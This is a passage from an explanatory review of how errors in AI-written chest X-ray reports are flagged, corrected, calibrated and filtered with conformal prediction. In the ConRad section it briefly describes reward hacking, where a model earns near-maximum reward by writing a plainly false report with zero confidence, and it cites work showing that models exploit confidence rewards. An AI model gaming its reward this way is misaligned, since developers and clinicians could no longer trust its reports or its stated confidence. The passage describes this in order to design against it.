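| Text verifier, 3 billion parameters | 0.841 | 0.754 |

On MAIRA-2's reports, the methods performed too similarly to rank. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.815 to 0.853 for the smaller verifier and 0.798 to 0.839 for ReXTrust. On CheXagent's reports, the larger verifier remained useful, while ReXTrust did worse than guessing. ReXTrust still had the highest accuracy, 80.5%, because it classified every sentence as correct and most of them were.

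The 0.411 came from reusing a hidden-state classifier trained on a different report model. The researchers did not train a classifier on CheXagent's own hidden states, so those may still be useful.

#### What the verifier cannot know

The Stanford verifier learns which kinds of sentences tend to be wrong in a given context, but it never receives the image, so it can't check a sentence against the patient's X-ray. If two patients have the same request and the same draft, both drafts must get the same scores, even if only one patient has a pneumothorax, and no threshold can separate them. The same is true of X-rays that produce the same encoder output.

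The paper's examples suggest that the verifier relies heavily on the type of sentence. "No pneumothorax" appears as a complete sentence in three of them, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92. Mild degenerative changes of the spine appear in two, with scores of 0.09 and 0.14. These are only a few selected reports, but the scores are consistent with a verifier that has learned how often each kind of sentence occurs in the references.

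The labels reinforce this pattern. Radiologists often leave out minor changes of the spine, and any correct finding missing from the reference is labelled an error. The verifier can therefore learn to treat true findings as doubtful when radiologists seldom mention them. A sentence can also be labelled wrong because of how the radiologist divided the text. If the reference rules out an effusion in one sentence and a pneumothorax in the next, neither sentence alone entails "no effusion or pneumothorax". RadNLI's mistakes add further errors to the labels.

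A verifier with these limits can still reach an AUROC of 0.834 if the test examples contain clues to the right answer. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers that should check a statement against both the patient's report and a cited reference text. As a control, they included a simple program based on word counts that never received the patient's report. It reached an AUROC of 0.966, higher than all the general language models and existing public verifiers in the study. The statement and citation evidently contained enough clues for the program to score well without the report.

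The researchers therefore added a stricter test that paired examples with the same statement and citation but different patient reports, one of which contradicted the statement. A verifier that ignores the report can only guess which example is correct, so it scores 0.5. The best verifiers scored about 0.9. The same test would work with images, by pairing one sentence with two X-rays, only one of which supports it. The Stanford verifier would score exactly 0.5, because it receives no image.

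Thomas and colleagues list image input and better-calibrated scores as future work. Their verifier can also help choose among several drafts, but it still cannot check them against the image.

### Checking statements against the image

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that existing checks generally do not test whether each clinical phrase relates to the current image. Several newer methods try to test this, usually with a separate image model.

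One design gives the language model evidence from the image. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026), an image classifier first scores the X-ray for nine findings, and a language model then compares these scores with the report. The language model flags findings that the report affirms despite a low score, and findings with a high score that the report denies, hedges on or does not mention. The method can therefore detect omissions, which the sampling, hidden-state and text-only methods cannot, because they score only what the report says.

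In an earlier version of the researchers' test, a model could do well using only the report. They then built groups of four examples by pairing each of two reports with each of two sets of scores, so that every report and every set of scores appeared in one correct pair and one incorrect pair. A method that uses only one of the two inputs gets exactly half the answers right. The language model got 98.5% right, compared with 80.5% for a program that looked for keywords and negations.

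These rates measure how well the language model judged whether the classifier's scores agreed with the report, not how well it detected real errors. The scores came from other patients' X-rays. If the classifier misses a pneumothorax, the language model can compare the scores with the report perfectly and still approve a false "no pneumothorax".

#### Phrase-grounded checking and the figure of 0.997

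In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes the image and one finding from the draft, predicts whether the finding is real, and draws a box around its location. To create training errors, they reversed findings, moved them or replaced them with others, producing 27 million false image-finding pairs. On four datasets, the model distinguished real findings from false ones with 90 to 94% accuracy.

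The paper's most striking number is a concordance of 0.997 with the ground truth. Concordance measures how closely two sets of numbers agree in value:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two averages, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ the variances, and $s_{xy}$ the covariance. It equals 1 only if the two numbers in every pair are identical.

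Each number in this study is an average error score for one report generator on one dataset, covering both the findings and their locations. The study tested seven generators on four datasets, which gives 28 pairs. For MAIRA-2 on one dataset, for example, the error score was 0.619 according to the fact-checking model and 0.633 according to the ground truth.

The 0.997 therefore shows that the model can estimate a generator's average error, which would help a hospital compare generators without writing reference reports. It does not show that the model flags the right sentences. If 20 of 100 sentences are wrong and a checker flags 20 of the correct ones, it estimates the error rate correctly at 20% without finding any of the errors.

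The accuracy of 90 to 94% is better evidence about individual findings, but it was measured on artificial errors. A random replacement may be easier to detect than the errors a report model makes, such as wrongly reporting edema in a patient with an enlarged heart.

#### Covering part of the image

*Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (2026) also tests whether a statement depends on the image. The software locates the region that a positive finding refers to and covers it. If covering the region doesn't change the finding, the method counts the finding as a hallucination, even if it is true. This could catch a lucky guess, which a comparison with the reference report would accept. But the method extracts only positive findings, so it would not check "no pneumothorax".

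Most of this work still uses chest X-rays. *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty* (2026) instead tests an image-based verifier on 1,904 image-report pairs from CT and MRI. The researchers deliberately induced the errors in these reports too, so the results are weak evidence of how often the verifier would catch spontaneous errors.

### Correcting the flagged statements

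A system can also rewrite a flagged sentence instead of leaving it to the radiologist. In *Automatic Correction of Generative AI Reports using Fact-Checking Model-guided LLMs*, Mahmood, Yan and Syeda-Mahmood turn the output of a phrase-grounded checker into instructions for the language model Llama 3.2:

| Checker's result | Instruction |
|---|---|
| The finding and its location are correct | Leave the sentence alone |
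| The draft reports a finding that is absent | Remove it or state that it is absent |
| The draft denies a finding that is present | State that it is present |
| The finding is correct but the location is wrong | Delete the location |
| The checker's own outputs conflict | Leave the sentence alone |

In the worked case, a successful correction would change "small right pleural effusion" to "small pleural effusion". The sentence would no longer be false, but the doctor would not know which side to treat. The method cannot add findings that the draft omits, and it does not correct severity or measurements.

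The corrected reports matched the references better for all seven generators. RadGraph F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.63 for MAIRA-2 and from 0.52 to 0.67 for RGRG. But automatic correction can also introduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, the language model changes a sentence that rules out a pneumothorax into one that reports it. If the checker were wrong, the corrected report would describe an emergency that didn't exist. In another example, the system removes a false effusion but leaves "Right atelectasis still remains", which implies a comparison with an earlier exam.

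*CheXPoT* (2026) uses an image classifier to look for evidence of each finding, removes findings without support and rewrites the report. For reports by MedGemma-4B, precision rose from 19.2% to 46.8% and F1 from 23.0% to 49.4%. More than half of the findings in the corrected reports were still wrong by this measure. The figures imply that recall, the share of reference findings included in the report, rose from about 29% to 52%. Removing statements would not normally raise recall, so part of the gain probably came from something else, such as findings added during the rewrite.

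#### Replacing invented measurements

Measurements are easier to correct because software can take them again. *FactCheXcker* focuses on breathing tubes, which accounted for 78% of the measurements in the reports of the models it tested. Doctors need to know how far the tip of the tube is from the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. The system works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the draft and writes a query, such as "measure the distance between the endotracheal tube and the carina".
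2. It then writes a short program that calls specialised image models. One checks whether there is a tube, and another locates its tip and the carina. The program converts the distance from pixels to centimetres, using the pixel size recorded with the original image.
3. An updating step replaces the old measurement or, if there is no tube, deletes the phrase.

The system also states whether the tube is in the right place, defined as 3 to 7 cm above the carina. The researchers had to write this as a fixed rule because their language model, GPT-4o mini, could not reliably compare a number with a threshold.

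*FactCheXcker* reduced the mean measurement error across 11 report models from 1.93 to 0.82 cm. The conference abstract says that all 11 models improved, but the full results show that ten improved and one, RadFM, got worse (from 0.65 to 1.04 cm). A radiology team reviewed 20 failures and found that the system had mistaken something else for the tube in 60% of them and that haze had hidden the carina in 35%.

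The system edits only drafts that already mention a tube, so it cannot help if the report model overlooks one. When the researchers ran it on every image, it found more of the tubes that the drafts had missed but also added many false mentions. As tested, it would not fix the "8 mm nodule" in the worked case either, because it had no tool for finding or measuring nodules.

### How much work the flags create

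Even a fairly accurate checker can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a hospital's model writes 6,000 sentences, 600 of them wrong, and the checker has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. It would flag 420 of the wrong sentences and 1,080 of the correct ones. If the scores of correct and wrong sentences follow bell curves of equal width, this sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83, close to that of the smaller Stanford verifier.

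| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Correct sentences | 1,080 | 4,320 | 5,400 |
| Total | 1,500 | 4,500 | 6,000 |

The radiologist gets 1,500 flags, of which only 420 (28%) mark actual errors. Checking each flag for 15 seconds would take over six hours, including four and a half hours on false alarms. Another 180 wrong sentences would go unflagged, and a radiologist who looked only at the flags would sign reports that still contained them. They make up 4% of the unflagged sentences, compared with an error rate of 10% across all sentences before the check.

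Precision depends heavily on how many sentences are wrong to begin with:

| Share of sentences that are wrong | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,700 | 2,100 | 78% | 900 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 420 | 28% | 180 |
| 2.6% | 1,278 | 109 | 9% | 47 |

Thomas and colleagues balanced their main test so that about half the sentences were wrong, as in the first row. The last row uses the error rate that radiologists found in MAIRA-X's sentences. As report models improve, the same checker raises more false alarms and finds fewer errors, so radiologists may start to ignore it.

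RadFlag raises fewer flags but misses more errors. If its results for MedVersa carried over to the 6,000 sentences with 600 errors, it would raise about 490 flags, a third as many for the radiologist to check. Of these, 170 would be right, and the other 430 errors would go unflagged. Precision would fall from 73% in the original test to about 34%, because only 10% of these sentences are wrong, compared with 37% in that test.

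A single threshold for all sentences also doesn't account for how serious an error would be. Missing a false "no pneumothorax" can do far more harm than checking a correct one, so developers could set a more sensitive threshold for urgent findings and accept more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for different types of finding because RadFlag's performance varied so much between them. But if a report model wrongly generates "no pneumothorax" in all ten samples, even a threshold of ten would not flag the sentence. A radiologist or an automated checker would need to look at the image to catch that error.

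## Making stated confidence match the error rate

A flag shows the radiologist where to look, but not how likely the sentence is to be wrong. If each sentence had a calibrated confidence score, a hospital could estimate how many errors it would miss by leaving certain sentences unchecked. Most of the scores in the previous section can't be used this way because they only rank sentences from safer to riskier.

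### Ranking errors and stating probabilities

A model can rank its sentences perfectly by confidence and still state misleading probabilities. If it gives every correct sentence a confidence of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, its AUROC is 1, but all the sentences marked 0.8 are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested their sampling-based uncertainty with a rank calibration error, which measures only whether more uncertain reports tend to be worse, so a model can do well on it even when its stated probabilities don't match its error rate.

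Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the probabilities themselves with the results. The software sorts *N* sentences into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct sentences in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\bigr|$$

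Take 100 sentences, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with 0.5:

| Stated confidence | Sentences | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. Developers could remove this error by replacing each number with the share of correct sentences in its group. In practice they would learn the replacements from held-out cases, a method called histogram binning. Replacing the numbers does not improve the ranking:

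| Confidence attached to the same 100 sentences | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.625 |
| 0.70 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.60 for every sentence | 0 | 0.5 |

The constant in the last row, like the constant 0.42 described earlier, is perfectly calibrated but useless because it gives every output the same confidence. A low ECE therefore means little without a measure of how well the confidence scores rank correct outputs above errors.

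### Why the logarithmic rule rewards honesty

To train a model to state its confidence accurately, developers need a reward that is highest on average when the stated number equals the real chance of being correct. The obvious choices don't meet this requirement. For example, suppose the reward equals the stated confidence if the sentence is correct and the negative of that number if it is wrong. For a sentence with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.12 and stating 1.0 gives 0.20, so the model learns to overstate its confidence.

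A reward without this flaw is called a proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which covers this kind of training for language models in general, gives the logarithmic score as an example. The reward is ln *q* if the sentence is correct and ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong, where *q* is the stated confidence. For a sentence with a 60% chance of being correct:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
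|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.204 | −0.357 | −0.865 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.984 |

Stating 0.9 earns slightly more when the sentence is correct, but the loss when it is wrong outweighs the gain. The same holds for any true probability *p*. The average reward is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and its slope with respect to *q* is

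$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The slope is positive when *q* is below *p*, zero when *q* equals *p*, and negative when *q* is above *p*, so the reward peaks at *q* = *p*. A wrong sentence with a confidence of exactly 1 would receive a reward of minus infinity, so developers limit confidence to a range from just above 0 to just below 1.

### How ConRad trains the confidence

ConRad, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues published in March 2026, applies this rule to radiology reports. One version states a single confidence for the whole report and the other states one after each sentence. Training works as follows:

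1. MedGemma-4B receives the chest X-rays and the Indication, writes the findings and adds a confidence from 0 to 10, which the software divides by 10.
2. The software compares the text with the reference report. For whole reports it uses the GREEN score, which weighs matched findings against significant errors. For single sentences it uses an adapted version that records only whether the reference supports the sentence.
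3. The logarithmic rule turns the confidence and the result into a reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several outputs for the same X-rays, compares their rewards and makes the better-rewarded confidence numbers more likely.

The training updates apply only to the tokens that state the confidence. If they also applied to the report, the model could get almost the maximum reward by writing an obviously false report and giving it a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows on practical datasets that models can exploit confidence rewards.

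The GREEN score *s* of a whole report can be any number from 0 to 1, so the reward becomes

$$R = \lambda\,[\,s \ln q + (1-s)\ln(1-q)\,]$$

where λ is a fixed scaling factor. The best *q* is now the GREEN score that the model should expect. A confidence of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that the report has a 25% chance of being free of errors. It predicts a GREEN score of 0.25.

### Results for whole reports

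Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared ConRad with six other methods of estimating confidence on MIMIC-CXR. The Pearson correlation in the table measures how closely the confidence follows the GREEN score, so it reflects ranking more than calibration.

| Method | Source of the confidence | ECE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalize Base | The untrained model states a number when asked | 0.642 | 0.136 |
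| Sequence Probability | Average probability of the report's tokens | 0.531 | 0.340 |
| Self-Consistency | Agreement between several sampled reports | 0.436 | 0.333 |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" when the model judges its own report | 0.399 | 0.166 |
| Verbalize Supervised | The model learns to copy GREEN scores appended to training reports | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Trained Probe | A small network predicts the GREEN score from hidden states | 0.121 | 0.372 |
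| ConRad | The model states a number after reinforcement learning | 0.106 | 0.431 |

The untrained model was extremely overconfident. Its reports had an average GREEN score of 0.257, so an ECE of 0.642 implies an average stated confidence of about 0.9. Supervised training reduced the calibration error but barely improved the correlation. Bani-Harouni and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which treats the numbers as unrelated labels. If the right answer is 8, it penalizes 7 as much as 1, whereas ConRad's reward penalizes a near miss less.

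ConRad's lead over the probe is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both measures (0.093 to 0.118 against 0.110 to 0.135 for ECE). The probe needs access to the model's hidden states but doesn't change how the model writes the report. Asking MedGemma to state a confidence lowered its average GREEN score from 0.283 to 0.257 before ConRad's training, perhaps because the request differed from the model's original training. ConRad's training then left report quality about the same, as intended, with a score of 0.252. The score with the probe was 0.299.

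The drop in ECE from 0.642 to 0.106 is weak evidence that ConRad learned to distinguish good reports from bad ones. The average GREEN score was 0.252, so a model that gave every report 3 out of 10 would have an ECE of only about 0.05. The correlation of 0.431 is better evidence, since giving every report the same score could not produce it. The comparison also favours the trained methods, because Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not test a recalibrated version of Sequence Probability. That method had a correlation of 0.340 without any training, and histogram binning would probably remove much of its calibration error.

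On IU-Xray, a smaller public dataset not used for training, ConRad reduced ECE from 0.310 to 0.034, so the training can carry over to other chest X-rays. The paper gives no correlation or AUROC for this test, which leaves open how well the confidence separated better reports from worse ones.

### Results for single sentences

Sentence-level confidence would be more useful, because it could direct the radiologist to a particular statement, but ConRad did less well at it. ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239 and AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633. Supervised training improved neither (ECE 0.446, AUROC 0.552).

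The paper gives the number of sentences above several confidence thresholds and their precision, which here is the share that the reference supports. Subtracting one threshold's totals from the next shows how often each level of confidence was right:

| Stated confidence | Sentences | Supported by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1,683 | 28% |
| 0.6 or 0.7 | 2,528 | 40% |
| 0.8 or 0.9 | 2,053 | 56% |
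| 1.0 | 53 | 64% |

The confidence scores are in the right order but far too high. A doctor who read "8 out of 10" as an 80% chance would be badly misled. The reference supported 42.1% of sentences, so answering 4 out of 10 every time would give an ECE of about 0.02. It would also earn a better logarithmic score than ConRad, about −0.68 per sentence, compared with the −0.74 or worse that the table roughly implies. Training therefore stopped well short of the best result its reward allows, even though Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained until convergence.

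The scoring rule is probably not the main obstacle. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025), an earlier study without images, used the same rule to train the language model Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. Trivia answers are short and easy to mark, whereas a report sentence may count as wrong only because the radiologist didn't mention the finding. The image encoder may also lose details the model needs to judge its own sentence. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the two studies used different models.

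*Rewarding Doubt* also shows that calibration doesn't always carry over to new material. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the trivia-trained model had a higher AUROC than the untrained model, but its ECE was no better (0.293 versus 0.282).

### What filtering by confidence achieves

ConRad does not make the model write better reports, so any benefit has to come from what people or software do with the numbers. One option is to delete every sentence below a threshold. The last two columns follow from the published counts:

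| Sentences kept | Number | Precision | Supported sentences lost | Unsupported sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 0.421 | 0% | 0% |
| Confidence of at least 6 out of 10 | 4,634 | 0.471 | 18% | 33% |
| At least 8 | 2,106 | 0.560 | 56% | 75% |
| Exactly 10 | 53 | 0.642 | 99% | 99% |

A threshold of 8 removes three quarters of the unsupported sentences, but also more than half of the supported ones. Precision keeps rising with the threshold, but at 10 so few sentences remain that the reports are useless, and their GREEN score falls from 0.262 to 0.097. The untrained model's confidence was a worse filter. The 1,379 sentences it scored 10 had a precision of only 0.447, compared with 0.425 for all its sentences.

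Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review instead of deleting them. Flagging every sentence with a stated confidence below 8 would mark 4,211 of the 6,317 sentences, and 65% of those are unsupported. That is only slightly better than picking sentences at random, since 58% of all the sentences are unsupported. Of the unflagged sentences, 44% are also unsupported, so the radiologist couldn't safely skip them. A threshold of 6 would flag 1,683 sentences, 72% of them unsupported, but would catch only a third of all the unsupported sentences.

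### Whether the confidence predicts what clinicians think

In a small clinical test, three raters scored every sentence in 50 reports on a five-point scale from "reject" to "accept". Bani-Harouni and colleagues then compared the report-level confidence with the average rating and with whether a majority of the raters had given every sentence at least 4 points.

| Clinicians' judgement | Method | Spearman correlation | AUROC | ECE |
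|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | Verbalize Base | 0.069 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Average rating | ConRad | 0.268 | 0.644 | 0.099 |
| Every sentence accepted | Verbalize Base | −0.036 | 0.489 | 0.842 |
| Every sentence accepted | ConRad | 0.103 | 0.610 | 0.220 |

ConRad did better on every measure, but the evidence is weak. With 50 reports, a correlation of 0.268 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.5. Judging by the untrained model's ECE of 0.842, the raters probably fully accepted no more than about seven reports, too few for a reliable AUROC. A hospital that wanted to sign off high-confidence reports after a quick look would need the second kind of judgement, for which the correlation was only 0.103.

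ConRad's confidence predicts agreement with a reference report rather than accuracy about the image. Training therefore lowers the model's confidence in a real nodule that the radiologist overlooked, and rewards confidence in an "unchanged" that the model had no way to verify. Many original reports failed the image check in the CLARITY study, so even perfect calibration to such reports could mislead a doctor. Calibrating to the image itself would require radiologists to judge thousands of sentences, or tests such as CT that show the finding more clearly.

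### Calibrating "likely" and "may represent"

Radiologists rarely express doubt in numbers. They use phrases such as "likely" and "may represent", which also need to match the error rate. A finding described as "likely" should be present about as often as readers expect.

Readers first have to agree on what a certainty phrase means. In *Communication in radiology*, a study at a cancer centre, radiologists and referring doctors ranked certainty phrases similarly on average, but individuals differed widely. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability for each of 2,066 uncertain findings in MIMIC-CXR reports. They had four language models choose the more certain sentence in each of a set of pairs, then ranked 42 phrases from the results. Two radiologists judged example sentences to set the ends of the scale, which gave 0.17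 for "less likely" and 0.84 for "most likely". The ranking agreed with six doctors on 78% of 50 test pairs. These probabilities describe how certain the wording sounds, not how often the finding was present.

*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 983 CT reports with the patients' final diagnoses. Appendicitis was confirmed in 0.8% of patients with a negative report, 35.5% with an indeterminate one and 95.2% with a positive one, so the radiologists' wording helped predict the diagnosis. But the study counted "likely appendicitis" as positive, together with reports that stated the diagnosis without doubt, so it can't show whether "likely" by itself was well calibrated.

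In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the sampling method, tested individual phrases. They collected 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital, each covering a chest X-ray and a CT scan of the same patient within 12 hours. Because CT shows more detail, they treated the CT report as the truth and checked how often it confirmed findings the X-ray report called "possible" or "likely".

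To calculate an ECE, they had to turn phrases into numbers. A single number per phrase would hide the disagreement between readers, so they gave each phrase a range of probabilities, based on a survey of 142 radiologists. As an example, they suggest a bell-like curve centred on 0.5 for "maybe". If the scale from 0 to 1 is split into five equal groups, a "maybe" finding would count as 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 of a finding in the groups from lowest to highest. The rest of the ECE calculation stays the same.

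The radiologists tended to be underconfident with weak phrases such as "possible", meaning that the findings were present more often than the phrase suggested, and overconfident with strong ones such as "likely". They were also underconfident about atelectasis, which is common, and overconfident about infection, which is harder to identify on an X-ray. Word choice varied between radiologists, with one often using "may" and another preferring "likely".

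The researchers then calculated how much each possible change of phrase would lower the ECE and chose a set of replacements that kept the overall use of phrases similar. They advised radiologists to write "may" instead of "present" or "likely" for edema, and "may" instead of "absent" for atelectasis. These changes reduced the ECE on held-out reports. Radiologists can follow such advice more easily than an instruction to multiply their confidence by 0.8, but nobody has tested whether they would adopt it.

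The results depend on the CT reports, which can be wrong or uncertain, and on the language model that extracted the findings from both sets of reports. Patients who have a CT scan within hours of an X-ray may also be unusually ill or hard to diagnose. Writing "may" more often brings a report's stated confidence closer to its accuracy, but it doesn't detect more cases of edema.

The method also works on the phrases a language model uses to express confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of general questions designed to invite common misconceptions, it cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.22 to 0.10. On SciQ, a set of science questions where GPT-4o was already well calibrated, ECE did not improve (0.07 before and 0.08 after).

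A report-writing model would need its own set of replacements, because it may not use phrases as radiologists do. In *CheXthought* (2026), people reading chest X-rays expressed uncertainty more often when image quality was poorer, in 84.1% of their written explanations compared with 44.2% for good-quality images. In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to express doubt and then look again at the doubtful part of the X-ray. The model used "appears" 8.11 times per thousand words, compared with 2.03 in radiologists' reports, and "suggestive of" 4.74 times, compared with 0.49. If a model writes "appears" four times as often, the word may imply a different probability than it does in a radiologist's report. Developers would have to check how often the model's "appears" statements are correct before a doctor could rely on the word.

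## Setting an error limit with conformal prediction

ConRad's confidence scores for sentences were far too high, but they ranked the sentences in roughly the right order. Conformal prediction can still use these scores because it only needs a threshold that keeps a defined error below a chosen rate.

Researchers have applied conformal prediction to radiology reports in two main ways. Claim filtering removes doubtful claims from a draft. Set methods return several unedited drafts, chosen so that at least one is acceptable in, say, 70% of cases.

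### Removing claims below a threshold

In claim filtering, software splits a draft into single claims, and a model gives higher scores to claims that are more likely to be correct. The software then deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose a hospital wants no more than 10% of its filtered reports to contain a wrong claim. It has 99 held-out drafts in which someone has labelled every claim. The calibration takes three steps:

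1. For each draft, the software finds the lowest threshold that leaves no wrong claim. This is the score of the draft's highest-scoring wrong claim, or the bottom of the scale if every claim is correct.
2. It sorts the 99 thresholds from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the 90th smallest and applies it to all new drafts.

With invented scores, the draft in the worked case might look like this:

| Claim | Label | Score |
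|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | Correct | 0.91 |
| Heart size is normal | Correct | 0.84 |
| Small right pleural effusion | Wrong | 0.62 |
| Unchanged from the prior exam | Wrong | 0.55 |
| 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe | Wrong | 0.30 |

This draft needs a threshold of 0.62. If the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds were 0.88, the filter would keep only "No pneumothorax" and delete the correct statement about the heart.

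For *n* held-out drafts and an error limit α, the software takes the *k*th smallest threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and here *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The *n* + 1 counts the new draft as the hundredth case. The new draft also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new draft is the same kind of case as the others, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the hospital's threshold, so the filter removes every wrong claim.

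The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score raises the threshold and leaves less in the reports. A 10% limit requires at least nine held-out drafts, and a 1% limit requires at least 99.

### What the guarantee averages over

The argument depends on the held-out and new cases being exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Cases drawn at random from the same group of patients are exchangeable, but several X-rays of one patient may not be, because they tend to produce similar errors. Kontogeorgis and colleagues therefore kept only each patient's first study for their conformal tests, which reduced the 3,269 studies in the MIMIC-CXR test set to 293.

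Even when cases are exchangeable, the limit applies to the average over patients. Suppose 80% of a hospital's X-rays are normal, and filtered reports contain an error for 5% of the normal X-rays and 30% of the abnormal ones. The overall error rate is 10%, which meets the 10% limit, but the rate for patients with abnormal X-rays is three times as high.

The limit also holds only on average across the held-out sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 drafts, chance alone can make the threshold too low or too high. For about 95% of sets of this size, the true error rate would be between 5% and 17%.

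Empty reports also count as free of errors. If the filter removes all the text from 60% of reports and 10% of all reports contain an error, a quarter of the reports with any text contain an error. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a study of general text tasks, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend publishing the share of outputs that are not empty and the accuracy of those outputs.

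### How much text the filter removes

In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested claim filtering on 500 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each from a different patient. They applied their method, ConfLVLM, to three report-generating models, including MAIRA-2. BiomedCLIP, a small model that measures how well a text matches a medical image, scored the claims. GPT-4o labelled a claim correct only if the reference report entailed it.

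ConfLVLM kept errors within the chosen limits but left very little text. The researchers set targets of 60 to 90% for the share of filtered reports with no errors. At every target, the filter removed more than 85% of MAIRA-2's claims, and it often removed all of them. In one example, all eight of MAIRA-2's draft claims were normal findings. With a 10% error limit, the only claim left was that there was no sign of pneumonia. Looser limits restored "no pleural effusion" and then "the lungs are clear", but none restored "no pneumothorax". The method does not penalise omissions, including this one.

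Developers can keep more text by tolerating some errors. ConfLVLM gives a claim 3 points if it contradicts the reference, 2 if it is implausible and the reference does not mention it, and 1 if it is plausible but the reference does not mention it. MAIRA-2's unfiltered reports had a median of 7 points. Allowing up to 3 points per report cut the share of empty reports by more than half. But a false "no pneumothorax" scores 3 points, so a report could contain one and still meet the limit.

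The study's best-known result, a fall in the error rate from 87.8% to 10.0%, comes from descriptions that the general-purpose model LLaVA-1.5 wrote for everyday photographs. The detailed results show that this rate is the share of descriptions with at least one error, although the abstract describes it as the error rate of claims. The filter removed 95.3% of the wrong claims, but its F1 score of 0.504 implies that only about a third of the claims it removed were wrong.

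After filtering, a language model joins the remaining claims into readable text, but the guarantee covers only the claims before this step. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that this rewriting can introduce new false claims, and proposes calibrating how the model samples its answers instead of removing claims afterwards.

A better score would let more correct text through. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) shows the image to the same model again, asks whether each claim is true, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. This score left fewer outputs empty than ConfLVLM's did, but the tests used photographs and invoices, not X-rays.

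### Flagging sentences or approving whole reports

Developers can also use the threshold to flag sentences, which keeps the draft intact. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical summaries, including impressions that a language model wrote from the findings sections of MIMIC-CXR reports. It set a limit of 15% on the share of summaries containing an unsupported sentence without a flag. On the radiology summaries, the actual rate was 5.7%. CARE flagged 24.4% of the sentences and caught 82.9% of the unsupported ones.

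Only 6.6% of the sentences were unsupported, so these figures imply that about 22% of the flags were correct. Rejecting whole summaries under the same limit was more wasteful, discarding 28 to 84% of them across the study's datasets. CARE checked summaries against text, which is easier than checking a report against an X-ray. Having a text source also let it identify important findings missing from the summary. In a small test on other kinds of medical documents, however, clinicians edited unsupported sentences about equally often with and without a flag.

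RadFlag also sets its threshold with conformal prediction, but Zhang and colleagues limit only how many correct sentences it flags. RadFlag can therefore miss 72% of MedVersa's wrong sentences despite its formal guarantee.

*Conformal Alignment* (2024) instead selects whole chest X-ray reports to trust. Its guarantee limits the share of approved reports that fail to match the reference. A report matches if at least 12 of its 14 CheXbert labels agree with the reference, so it could miss both a pneumothorax and an effusion and still count. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses the same report model and adds a reward for definite statements, so the software does not just approve the vaguest reports.

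| Source | Action | Error that the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Delete claims | Reports that still contain too much error |
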